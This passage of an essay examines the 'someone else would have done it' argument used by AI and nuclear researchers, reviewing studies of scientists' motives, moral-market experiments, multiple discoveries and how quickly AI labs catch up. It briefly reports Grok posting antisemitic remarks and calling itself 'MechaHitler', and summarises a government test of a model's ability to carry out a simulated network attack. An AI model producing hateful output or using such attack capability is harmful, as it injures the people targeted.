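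Enjoyment may affect which parts of a job people do, as well as how hard they work. *Why do we contribute to open source software?* cites a large 2007 study that attributed 28 per cent of developers' hours to fun. It adds that developers may need some other incentive for work they like less, such as technical support. If AI researchers resemble them, a company that relies on its staff's enthusiasm would get plenty of new methods but too little tedious checking. However, the open-source developers were writing software such as device drivers, and hardly any of them could have thought their work dangerous.

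### Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, saw the same absorption in the hackers around him as a compulsion like gambling. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described dishevelled young men who sat at their consoles for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, had food brought to them and slept on cots near the machine. Ordinary hard-working programmers, he argued, use the computer to solve a problem, but for these compulsive programmers the problem is a pretext for being at the computer. They start grandiose projects, seldom document or finish them, and respond to each failure with another patch, as a losing gambler adjusts his system without doubting that it will work.

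Weizenbaum attributed the compulsion to power. A programmer creates a small universe and alone sets its laws, which the machine always follows. This is close to Dyson's account of nuclear weapons, except that the programmer's power is confined to the machine. Weizenbaum feared that the attitude would spread further. He saw the compulsive programmer as an extreme case of a wider faith in technical mastery, and he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychotherapist, even if computers could perform them. He also thought that believing technology was inevitable eased the consciences of the people who produced it.

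John McCarthy, who by then ran an AI laboratory at Stanford, attacked the book in a review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He called it moralistic and incoherent, but his more serious objection was political. Weizenbaum forcefully condemned certain kinds of research without giving a clear rule for identifying them, and McCarthy warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by authoritarians. An official who wants to suppress some research for his own reasons can easily use a vague charge of immorality to do so.

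McCarthy was not a neutral reviewer, since Weizenbaum was condemning the field that McCarthy had named and led. But he was right about the vagueness, and the same criticism applies to the portrait of the programmers. Weizenbaum drew it from what he had seen at MIT, without counting how many programmers were like this or following what became of them. The hackers' own accounts of the same nights are mostly happy. A label such as "compulsive" also makes a moral judgement sound like a diagnosis. The portrait's most useful detail is one that Weizenbaum treated as a symptom. These men hardly cared what their programs were for, so the pull he described was just as strong when the program was worthless.

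### The thrill of risk and the pull of the forbidden

In *Edgework* (1990), which draws on years spent among skydivers, the sociologist Stephen Lyng asked why people risk their lives for fun. He argued that they value the skill of keeping control when a situation is close to chaos. They approach an edge, between life and death or between consciousness and unconsciousness, to use that skill and to feel more alive than they do in ordinary work. Many skydivers believe that they survive because they are skilled, and tend to conclude that a jumper who died lacked the ability. They have little interest in pure gambling, where skill makes no difference.

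Some of this resembles the attitude of confident scientists. Lansdale complained at the 1954 hearing that the "more brilliant people" at Los Alamos imagined themselves competent in fields they knew nothing about, and a developer who is sure of being the safest person to build AI may be making the same mistake. Musk called the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying" at the event where he presented his fastest work. But a skydiver mostly risks his own life, at a moment he chooses, and finds out within minutes whether he has succeeded. Someone who trains an AI model is in no special danger while doing it, and if the fears about AI are justified, the risk falls on everybody. Some researchers may enjoy the sense of being close to something momentous, but that is a looser idea than Lyng's, and he did not test it.

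Prohibition might attract people too. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that when people lose a freedom they thought they had, or believe they are about to lose it, they want it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. In one experiment from that period, students who expected to choose a record to keep came to like one of the records better after learning that they could not have it. The MIT hackers' reaction to locked doors fits the theory well.

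Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor found similar feelings among people who broke into computers. *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998) draws on interviews and questionnaires with hackers, and on conversations with the security professionals who opposed them. The hackers gave a mixture of motives: a compulsion that some called addiction, curiosity about what was on the network, boredom with the rest of life, the thrill of power over a famous institution's machines, the respect of other hackers, and a belief that they were doing a service by finding security flaws. Jordan and Taylor treated these as reasons that a community develops and passes on, and were sceptical of explanations based on a disturbed individual, which is a helpful correction to Weizenbaum. But if hackers learn their reasons from each other, their answers are harder to interpret. A hacker who tells an interviewer about curiosity may be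 repeating what hackers are supposed to say, as The Mentor had done in Phrack twelve years before.

Controversy seems to deter scientists in ordinary employment more than it attracts them. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 researchers from leading American universities, in fields ranging from genetics to drug abuse. The researchers reported being affected more by informal pressures, such as the prospect of hostile activists, journalists or colleagues, than by formal rules. Several had avoided or dropped lines of work because of these pressures. These were recollections from a small sample, and a scientist who enjoyed provoking people might not say so in a telephone interview.

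Reactance also needs a prohibition, and AI researchers have seldom faced one. Nobody forbade Hinton to study neural networks, but most of his colleagues thought the approach would fail. Being told that something is impossible may motivate a researcher at least as much as a ban. In 1933 the eminent physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". According to The New Yorker, Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells his colleagues this story as a warning about how suddenly a breakthrough can come.

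### Priority, money and hope

Scientists want to be first, and the sociologist Robert Merton thought the institutions of science made them want this. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he noted that scientists, even modest ones, had often fought over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that recognition for original work is the main reward science offers, and that whoever comes second gets little of it. Scientists who care about advancing knowledge therefore also have to care about getting credit for their discoveries.

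This gives the replacement argument a curious relation to ambition. A researcher who believes that somebody else will make a discovery next month may conclude that her own work makes little difference to the world. But the same belief is an excellent reason to hurry, because next month the credit will go to the other person. Hinton thought that without him things might have been delayed "a week or two", and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The private reward for being first can be enormous even when the counterfactual impact is tiny. (How much the race for priority damages the work itself is a separate question, which economists have measured.)

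Few people cite prestige as their own motive, perhaps because it sounds worse than curiosity. Signs of it are easier to find in their conduct. At the July 2025 demonstration, Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world, a day after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner describes xAI as racing to catch and overtake OpenAI, and concludes that Musk put speed ahead of safety. This is a journalist's inference, but rivalry explains the hurry better than a wish to be alive to see the result.

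Money also draws researchers, and it best explains those who joined after the early years. By 2015 Google had bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars, and companies were hiring people with doctorates so fast that academics feared universities would have no talent left. Bostrom told The New Yorker that the incentive is steady as well as large, because even a one per cent improvement in Amazon's book recommendation algorithm is worth a lot. But money cannot explain the pioneers, because people who wanted to get rich in 1983 had more promising options. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, remembers Hinton as an obscure scientist and an "ebullient" advocate of an approach outside the mainstream.

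Unlike the other motives, the hope of large benefits might also justify the work. At the Royal Society meeting in 2015, Demis Hassabis described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence first and then using it "to solve everything else", and spoke of artificial scientists that would tackle climate change, disease and poverty. Bostrom told the same audience that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, although he was there to warn them about it. If the benefits are great enough and the danger small enough, a sober person could accept the danger without finding it exciting. But someone who already loves the work has a strong motive to overrate the benefits, so we can't tell from a statement of hope alone whether the person has estimated them carefully.

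### Dangerous work, or only hard work?

Most of these motives attract people to difficult, original or powerful things, whether or not they are dangerous. The clearest case is Hinton, who could hardly have been more enthusiastic about neural networks in 2015 than he was in 1983, when almost nobody feared them. Wright doubts that even Hinton grasped in 1983 how powerful his approach would become, and a danger he did not see cannot have drawn him to the subject. The MIT hackers likewise competed fiercely over a harmless routine for printing decimal numbers.

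Oppenheimer's change of mind is informative because both designs were for a hydrogen bomb, but he found only the later one "sweet." If danger itself had attracted him, the earlier design should have appealed to him too, but it had very little appeal. The comparison is imperfect, because a bomb that will work is more dangerous than one that has to be delivered by ox cart, and because he was defending himself when he compared the two designs. It still suggests that he was attracted by a good solution to the problem, and that the number of people the solution might kill did not make it less attractive.

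Dyson found the release of enormous energy irresistible, and that same energy makes a nuclear weapon terrible. A general AI system would interest researchers because it could do almost anything, and would frighten them for the same reason. Researchers who always choose the most powerful thing to work on will therefore often end up with the most dangerous, even if danger itself doesn't attract them.

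The evidence that thrill draws researchers to dangerous work is weak. Dyson was speaking to a film-maker, Oppenheimer to a board with power over his career, and Hinton in a crowd at the end of a conference. Each described a feeling, and people can't reliably tell what their feelings made them do. These men are also famous partly because they went ahead. Researchers who felt the same attraction but left the problem alone are seldom asked about it, so the available testimony may make the attraction look harder to resist than it is. A better study would offer researchers problems of equal difficulty, pay and prestige that differed only in their risk to other people, and see which they chose. It would also follow those who turned the dangerous problem down.

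Until someone does such a study, the testimony supports only the modest claim that fascination can keep people at work after they have recognised a danger. This apparently happened to Hinton in 2015, when he could name the harm he expected but still found the discovery too sweet to give up. There is much less reason to think that the danger itself attracted him.

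## Do people use the argument as an excuse?

In laboratory experiments, people often behave worse when they think somebody else would do the harm anyway. This shows that the replacement argument influences them, but they could be using it as a reason or as an excuse. A *reason* persuades people to act, and they would act differently if it turned out to be false. An *excuse* helps people do what they already wanted to do and feel better about it. It is hard to tell the two apart from interviews like those with the deepfake developers. Experiments make this easier because the experimenter decides who can use the argument.

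The basic test keeps the harm and the payment fixed and changes only whether another person would step in. Abellan proposed a simple version in the 2024 paper *If I don't buy it, someone else will*. A seller offers a product that harms a bystander if anyone buys it, and there are one, two or four possible buyers. Each later buyer gets a turn only if the earlier ones refuse. If buyers are more willing to buy when others are waiting, the replacement argument has probably affected their decision. If waiting buyers make no difference, people may repeat the argument without acting on it.

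However, someone who cares only about outcomes would also buy more readily when others were waiting. Researchers need further signs that the argument is an excuse, such as people exaggerating how replaceable they are, doing something they themselves call wrong, or responding to the words "someone else will" when nobody else can step in.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

In the best-known experiment on morals in markets, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. When they decided alone, 45.9 per cent accepted €10 to let it die. In a market, where a trade between a buyer and a seller killed the mouse, 75.9 per cent were willing, according to the summary in Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024).

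This is weak evidence about the replacement argument. Each participant could trade only once, so in every pair of traders at least one could have reduced the number of deaths by refusing. The comparison was also flawed because people who decided alone did so once, while the traders decided repeatedly. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the main result but attributed it to the repetition rather than the market.

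Falk and Szech's next experiment tested the argument more directly. They published it with Thomas Neuber as *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), and an earlier working paper with the same title (Falk and Szech, 2017) describes it in detail. The researchers brought 252 people, mainly undergraduates, to a concert hall in Bonn, showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber, and had them choose between €10 and a mouse's life. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were healthy animals that laboratories had bred but could not use, and would normally have gassed.

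Of the participants, 124 decided alone about one mouse each. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Anyone in a group who took the money got €10, and if even one member took it, all eight mice died. Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every mouse assigned to a group died, although about two in five group members had chosen to save them.

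Falk and Szech explained the difference with a simple model. Let *u* be the value that a participant places on €10, *c* the moral cost of causing the deaths, and *p* the probability that the participant's own choice decides whether the mice die. The participant takes the money if

*u* > *p* × *c*.

Someone deciding alone has *p* = 1. To use invented numbers, suppose the money is worth 10 units to her and she would count causing the deaths as a loss of 40. She refuses the money when she decides alone, but in a group she takes it once she thinks her chance of being decisive is below a quarter. (If eight deaths trouble her more than one, her *c* is higher in the group, which should make her more reluctant. The experiment may therefore understate the effect.)

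The participants' beliefs fit this model. People who thought they were more likely to be decisive were less likely to take the money, and of the 17 who expected everyone else in their group to refuse, only one took it. This pattern could partly be projection, since kind people may expect others to be kind. But about 18 per cent of those who saw no chance of being decisive still refused the money. They apparently followed a rule against killing that did not depend on the outcome.

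A second experiment, with 481 participants, replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took €10 for themselves, which cancelled the donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations, the share was 58.3 per cent. It was 72.1 per cent when group members chose in turn and knew the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donations, all but 8 of the 153 people who chose after that took the money. Among those who chose while the donations were still intact, 32.2 per cent took it.

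The researchers then surprised participants by asking them to make the same choice again. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups that decided simultaneously and 14.2 points in those that decided in turn, but hardly at all among people deciding alone. Group members had learned from the first round that their own restraint was unlikely to achieve much.

If people were inventing an excuse, one might expect them to exaggerate how selfish the others would be. Falk and Szech checked this by paying 87 uninvolved people to predict the results, and the participants' beliefs did not differ significantly from those predictions. Participants greatly overestimated their own influence. Given how people actually chose, the chance that seven others would all donate was about two in a thousand. This looks more like an honest but mistaken response to a reason than like self-deception.

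There is some evidence that people seek excuses, though. *Morals in multi-unit markets*, a 2020 working paper by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes another study by Falk and Szech, in which almost a third of participants chose to pay to make their own part in a questionable outcome less decisive. Someone who cared only about the outcome would have little apparent reason to do this.

The group experiments also differ from the situation Hinton described, since he claimed that another person would have taken his place. A participant who refuses the €10 does not free it for somebody else, because the other members make their own choices either way. Testing Hinton's claim requires a setting in which one person's refusal gives someone else the opportunity.

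### Markets in which everyone is replaceable

Ziegler and colleagues built such a setting in laboratory markets where five buyers and five sellers traded over four periods. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The possible profits depended on how many units the whole market had already traded, so everyone faced the same financial temptation.

The researchers varied how much each person could trade. In one market, each trader could exchange only one unit. A second market was three times as large, and each trader could exchange up to three units. In a third, any trader could serve the entire market, so if one person declined a profitable trade, another could make it. A separate group made the same kind of choice alone, as many times as the traders did, which avoided the flaw in the 2013 comparison.

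People behaved somewhat more selfishly in both markets with limits than alone. When anyone could serve the whole market, Ziegler and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the volume of trade from what they would expect if nobody cared about the vaccines. In that market, 83 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cancelled a relatively large donation, compared with 16 per cent in the single-unit market and 32 per cent in the three-unit market.

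Eighty-three per cent is far more than the few unscrupulous people who could in principle have produced the high volume by themselves, since nothing limited how much they traded. Trade was just as selfish in another version, in which participants knew that all the traders had close to average moral preferences. In further sessions, the researchers selectively revealed earlier results so that some traders expected more competition than others. Those who expected more competition traded more. Because the researchers had influenced these expectations, projection cannot explain the result.

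When Ziegler and colleagues asked participants about a person acting alone who takes €1 instead of making a €1.50 donation, 841 of 1,022 rated it socially inappropriate. Participants rated doing the same thing by trading as somewhat less inappropriate, but their ratings were about the same for all three markets. So traders who were easy to replace behaved much worse without thinking that replaceability made the behaviour more acceptable. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people use the argument as an excuse, but it isn't conclusive, because the ratings record what participants thought was socially appropriate, and a trader could believe that society was wrong about it.

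The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of *moral disengagement* predicts this combination. He argued that people can keep their moral standards but avoid condemning themselves, for example by spreading responsibility across a group or playing down the harm they do. The traders' stable standards and selfish conduct fit the theory well. The mouse and charity experiments fit it less well, because participants tended to exaggerate their influence on the outcome, when playing it down would have given them a better excuse.

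### When a social norm limits the excuse

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that the replacement argument works better in some situations than in others. They compared cases where another participant could take a selfish action if the first declined with cases where nobody else could. They also looked at whether there was a *social norm* against the action, meaning a shared understanding that it was wrong.

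In a 2015 seminar abstract, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling reported that when a clear norm condemned an action, people behaved as if only their own conduct mattered and ignored whether someone else could do it instead. Without a clear norm, they behaved as if only the outcome mattered, and were more willing to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. This may be because a norm tells people what they must not do themselves, even if someone else is willing to do it.

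The two later versions of the research differ in how strongly they state this result. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) wrote that their data "reveal a clear pattern" in which people do not use the excuse if a norm classifies the selfish action as immoral, and are more inclined to act selfishly if there is no norm and somebody else could take the action. In the abstract of the journal article (2023), they wrote only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm "can limit the impact" of the excuse. The abstract does not repeat either of the 2017 claims.

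The weaker wording matters because it is consistent with people still using the excuse despite a norm, but less than they would without one. It also suggests caution about whether the norm caused the difference. Experimenters can randomly assign whether a replacement is available, but a norm usually belongs to a particular action. Two actions with different norms are likely to differ in other ways too, such as who gets hurt or how familiar the choice is.

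The 2017 result is difficult to reconcile with Ziegler and colleagues' markets, where most participants recognised a norm against cancelling donations and broke it anyway. The word "erosion" can mean either that people's standards change or that they stop following them. Ziegler and colleagues found that standards changed a little in every market, but the large difference between markets was in how far people followed them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will follow a norm they still recognise when somebody else is ready to break it.

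One possible explanation is that traders can see other people breaking the norm. Researchers distinguish between an *injunctive norm*, what people approve of, and a *descriptive norm*, what people do. In a busy market the two can quickly diverge, because traders can take each cancelled donation as a sign that others do not care. Ziegler and colleagues report in their working paper that traders in the unrestricted markets did become too pessimistic about one another's morals. They apparently did not realise that the others might also be trading only because they felt replaceable. A norm may therefore limit the excuse mainly while people see each other following it. But neither team tested this directly, and the markets also differed from Bartling and Özdemir's experiments in the type of harm and the presence of bargaining.

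### Giving people the excuse in words

Most of these experiments changed whether somebody else really could cause the harm, but *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) changed only what people read. Danzer and Holzmann registered their plan publicly in advance and analysed the answers of 2,369 people chosen to represent the German population. Each participant made three choices: a flight or a train from Munich to Paris, an ordinary or an organic cotton T-shirt, and apples from New Zealand or from Germany. The first option in each pair was cheaper but caused higher carbon emissions.

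The purchases were imaginary, but some of the choices had real consequences. The researchers picked a fifth of the participants and carried out one of each person's choices. The participant received the €25 difference in price if that choice was the flight, and a climate charity received a donation if it was the train.

A control group saw only prices and emissions. An information group also read some background, for instance that tickets were still available and that both the plane and the train would run. A third group read the same background and a replacement excuse: "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". A fourth group read a *waste excuse*, that the seat might stay empty.

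Compared with the control group, people who read the replacement excuse were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight and 5.4 points more likely to choose the ordinary T-shirt, though the T-shirt result was statistically weaker. The excuse had no clear effect on the choice of apples. The waste excuse had larger effects, of 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt and 7.9 for the apples. (The replacement group happened to contain more supporters of the AfD, a party that opposes climate policies, than the control group, but the analysis adjusted for this.)

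Nobody else could take a participant's €25 or make the donation in their place, so the statement about another passenger had no bearing on what the choice would actually do. If the statement still changed people's choices, that would suggest they were using it as an excuse. But some participants may have answered as they would at a real ticket counter, where the statement could matter.

The fairest comparison is with the information group, because it had read the same background. In Holzmann (2026), *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, a dissertation that contains a later version of the study, only the waste excuse differed significantly from information alone. The replacement excuse, "someone else might", may have added a little to the effect of the background facts, or nothing. The study is therefore better evidence that excuses in general affect consumers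 than that the replacement excuse does.

Danzer and Holzmann also found that participants overestimated how many others made the selfish choice, by between 11 and 23 percentage points. In a follow-up one to two weeks later, telling some people the true figures did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse. So correcting a mistaken belief about other people does not necessarily make an excuse less attractive.

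Holzmann ran another experiment in which a second buyer really could replace the first. The first buyer could purchase everything on offer or leave some for the second, and each purchase caused emissions. Total purchases were higher than with only one buyer, but this seems to be mainly because second buyers took what the first had left, not because first buyers used the likelihood of replacement as an excuse to buy everything. Participants considered it less appropriate to buy everything when someone else was waiting, perhaps because that left the other person with nothing. Having a potential replacement can thus make people more restrained if they think that person has a claim to a share.

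### How much applies to AI researchers

None of these experiments studied people deciding whether to build AI. Participants risked €10 or €25, and their choices took a few minutes. An AI researcher who declines a job may lose a career, friends and the chance to work on the most interesting problem available. Having more at stake gives researchers more reason to want an excuse, but they also have more time to examine it, and it is not obvious which effect is stronger.

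The harm was also certain in most of the experiments. A mouse died or a charity lost money, and only the participants gained from it. An AI researcher may reasonably think the harm will never happen or the benefits will outweigh it, and would then have less need of the replacement argument. The experiments are more relevant to people who expect serious harm and continue anyway, as Hinton did in 2015. But the experiments did not test whether the argument consoles people afterwards, which is how Hinton later used it.

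Social norms are probably the most useful point of comparison. Most participants agreed that they should not cancel a vaccine donation for a euro. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about training more powerful models. Some consider it reckless, while Anthropic argues that careful people ought to do it. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement argument should be particularly persuasive in a field without an agreed norm. A clear professional norm might weaken the argument, but the results from the unrestricted markets suggest that a norm alone may not be enough when competitors are visibly ignoring it.

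Statements that AI is inevitable may also encourage people to work on it. Traders became more active when researchers led them to expect more activity from others. A prominent researcher who says that AI is coming regardless could have a similar effect on colleagues, even if the researcher means it as a warning. This extrapolates from small trades to careers, but a survey could test it by telling AI researchers different things about how many others would accept a job offer, then asking whether they would accept it themselves.

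We can learn much less from the experiments about the safer-hands version, because in all of them a replacement did the same harm as the person replaced, so nobody could claim to be the more careful choice. Falk and Szech mention a political example from October 2016, when Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a halt to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would have fewer scruples. Falk and Szech suspected that such refinements are often "mere excuses", because their participants behaved worse without needing any. But this does not show that Johnson was wrong about the other countries. To test his argument, researchers would need to include a replacement who does more harm, and check whether people still take the job when it pays nothing.

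An argument can be true even if people use it as an excuse, and sincerely believing it doesn't make it true. In the charity groups that decided simultaneously, at least two people in every group took the money, so any member who thought the donations were lost whatever he did was right, even if he was only looking for a reason to keep €10.

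## Would someone else have done it, and how soon?

Somebody else would probably have made most discoveries eventually, although there are feasible technologies that nobody built. This helps a researcher who relies on the replacement argument only if the other person would have come along soon, so the factual question is how much earlier a result arrives because of one person or group. If Hinton brought modern AI forward by a fortnight, he has some reason to feel consoled, but if he brought it forward by ten years, the world lost ten years in which it could have prepared.

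### One result and what people build on it

Removing one researcher may delay a result by a year but delay the things people build on it by more than a year, or not at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher, Ada, discovers a training method today that somebody else would otherwise discover in 12 months. A dangerous product based on the method needs another 24 months of work.

| Circumstances | Product arrives with Ada | Product arrives without Ada | Ada brings it forward by |
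|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else holds the product up | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| The product also needs chips that nobody can make before month 40 | month 40 | month 40 | 0 months |
| Without Ada's early success fewer people join the field, so the remaining work takes 30 months | month 24 | month 42 | 18 months |

Ada makes her discovery a year before anyone else would have in every case. If the product has to wait for chips, she can truthfully say that she made no difference to when it arrived. If her success drew people into the field, the 12-month gap between her and her nearest rival understates her effect by a third. Historians can often find out when a rival made the same discovery, but nobody can observe when the product would have arrived without her.

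### Discoveries made twice

The oldest evidence for replaceability is that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They argued that an invention depends on existing ideas and tools as well as on talent. Once those ideas and tools exist, several able people are likely to combine them.

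Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery was the normal case, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others had not dropped their work when they saw the result in print. He applied this even to geniuses such as Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, who had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Merton saw a genius as someone who makes by himself the discoveries that many lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them. Others might therefore have reached each of Kelvin's results without him, but it would have taken many people to reach them all.

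A list of discoveries that people made twice can't tell us how common they are, because nobody has compiled the matching list of discoveries that only one person was close to making. Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, showed how much this matters. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that exactly *k* people grasp a particular apple is then about

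*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻¹ / *k*!

which gives 184 apples with two hands on them and 61 with three. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had collected 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three, so the model fits quite well. But in the same model each picker has a 37 per cent chance of holding an apple that nobody else reached for. Scientists don't choose problems blindfolded, of course. The long list of multiples is nevertheless compatible with a good many discoveries for which no replacement was at hand.

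The lists also count discoveries as simultaneous when they were made many years apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel was replaceable in the sense that others made the same discovery, but they made it 34 years later.

### When scientists die or lose their posts

To get a better test, economists have studied events that remove scientists for reasons unrelated to their work. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their fields with similar fields whose stars lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work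 and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Other people filled the gap, but they did not do what the star would have done. This suggests that who leads a field affects where it goes, which counts against the no-difference version and gives some support to the safer-hands version. The study can't show what would have happened if the stars had never entered their fields, because they had already trained students and published their main ideas.

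In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that the deaths of 112 star life scientists led to a lasting fall of 5 to 8 per cent in their collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality. The collaborators' other colleagues did not make up for the loss of the stars' ideas.

From April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their scientists, while others lost none. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger compared the effect of these dismissals with that of Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The dismissals reduced output for decades, whereas the effect of the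 bombing faded. German universities could not simply hire equally good replacements, even though they had vacant posts and money for salaries.

But these were losses to departments, and most of the dismissed scientists went on working elsewhere. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, estimated that American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. So even when an employer finds someone very hard to replace, the world may not get the result much later.

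### How quickly AI developers catch up

In AI, we can measure how long a leading company's rivals take to match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and Epoch's count in July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

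The seven-week figure tracks models rather than companies, so it doesn't measure how long a rival takes to catch up. When OpenAI overtakes its own earlier model, the lead changes even though no other company has replaced OpenAI. Many of the margins are also tiny. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about three weeks later, at 153.8, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than nine points wide.

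A more useful comparison is how long other companies took to match one model. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 in Epoch's table, on 7 August 2025. Google's first model in the table to pass 150 came out a little over three months later, and Anthropic's came out after six months, though Anthropic had missed by less than half a point in November. Meta took eight months, and the Chinese company Moonshot eight and a half. These figures suggest that if OpenAI had never existed, the world would still have had a model this good by Christmas, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else would have changed.

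Moonshot's model was also *open-weight*, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that once reached 14 months. Epoch AI found no Chinese model at the frontier in that period.

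Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from its predecessors. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thought would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, as The Decoder reported.

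OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had managed 6 of 10, and had solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models confidently, since a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also warned that its results did not show how the models would perform against companies that were defending themselves.

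OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days in response to Mythos Preview, so the two companies must have been approaching the same ability at the same time. This supports the replacement argument. If Anthropic had never built its model, another company would have had one of roughly comparable ability within weeks of when Anthropic actually announced Mythos Preview. The true interval is longer than 16 days, because Anthropic had the model for some time before announcing it.

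Even a short head start can be valuable if people use it. Anthropic's partners were already finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview before the public could use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Other models were available by June, so Mythos Preview may not be responsible for the whole increase. But if early access sped up the repairs, it mattered which company built such a model first and how it used its lead, even though a rival was close behind.

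### Why a short lag can mislead

The time a follower takes is different from the time it would have taken if the leader had not existed, because followers learn from leaders. The simplest thing they learn is that something is possible. This *demonstration effect* can save years, because a research manager will pay for an expensive experiment much more readily once somebody else has made it work. When OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, it reported that training its models to reason at length before answering improved them greatly, but it did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, a little over four months later. DeepSeek's engineers solved hard problems themselves, but they already knew that the approach was worth the money.

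Followers also use the leader's papers and hire its staff. The students who imitated GPT-2 worked from what OpenAI had published. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's closest rivals, began with people who had trained OpenAI's models, so its speed doesn't prove that others would have built similar models as soon without OpenAI.

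The leader may change what its rivals want to do as well as what they can do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users in January. Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. But Hinton told Zhao, in the conversation that TMTPost published, that Google already had large chatbots working quite well and had not released them, partly because it did not want to interfere with its search business. Google could have done the same as OpenAI at short notice, but it had little wish to until ChatGPT put it under pressure. Nobody knows how long it would have waited without that pressure, and the ten-week gap can't be used to estimate it.

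A lag can also make a leader look less replaceable than it was. Merton pointed out that scientists who have been beaten to a discovery often move to another problem, so no second discovery is recorded. A company that sees its rival's product succeed may likewise abandon a similar project, or lose the staff and investors it needed to finish. This is probably less common in AI, where companies have usually copied their rivals' successes.

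The catch-up times are therefore good evidence about whether one company could stop a technology by quitting today, when its rivals already have the knowledge, staff and chips, but much weaker evidence about whether that company made a difference by entering the field years ago.

### Christiano's few days

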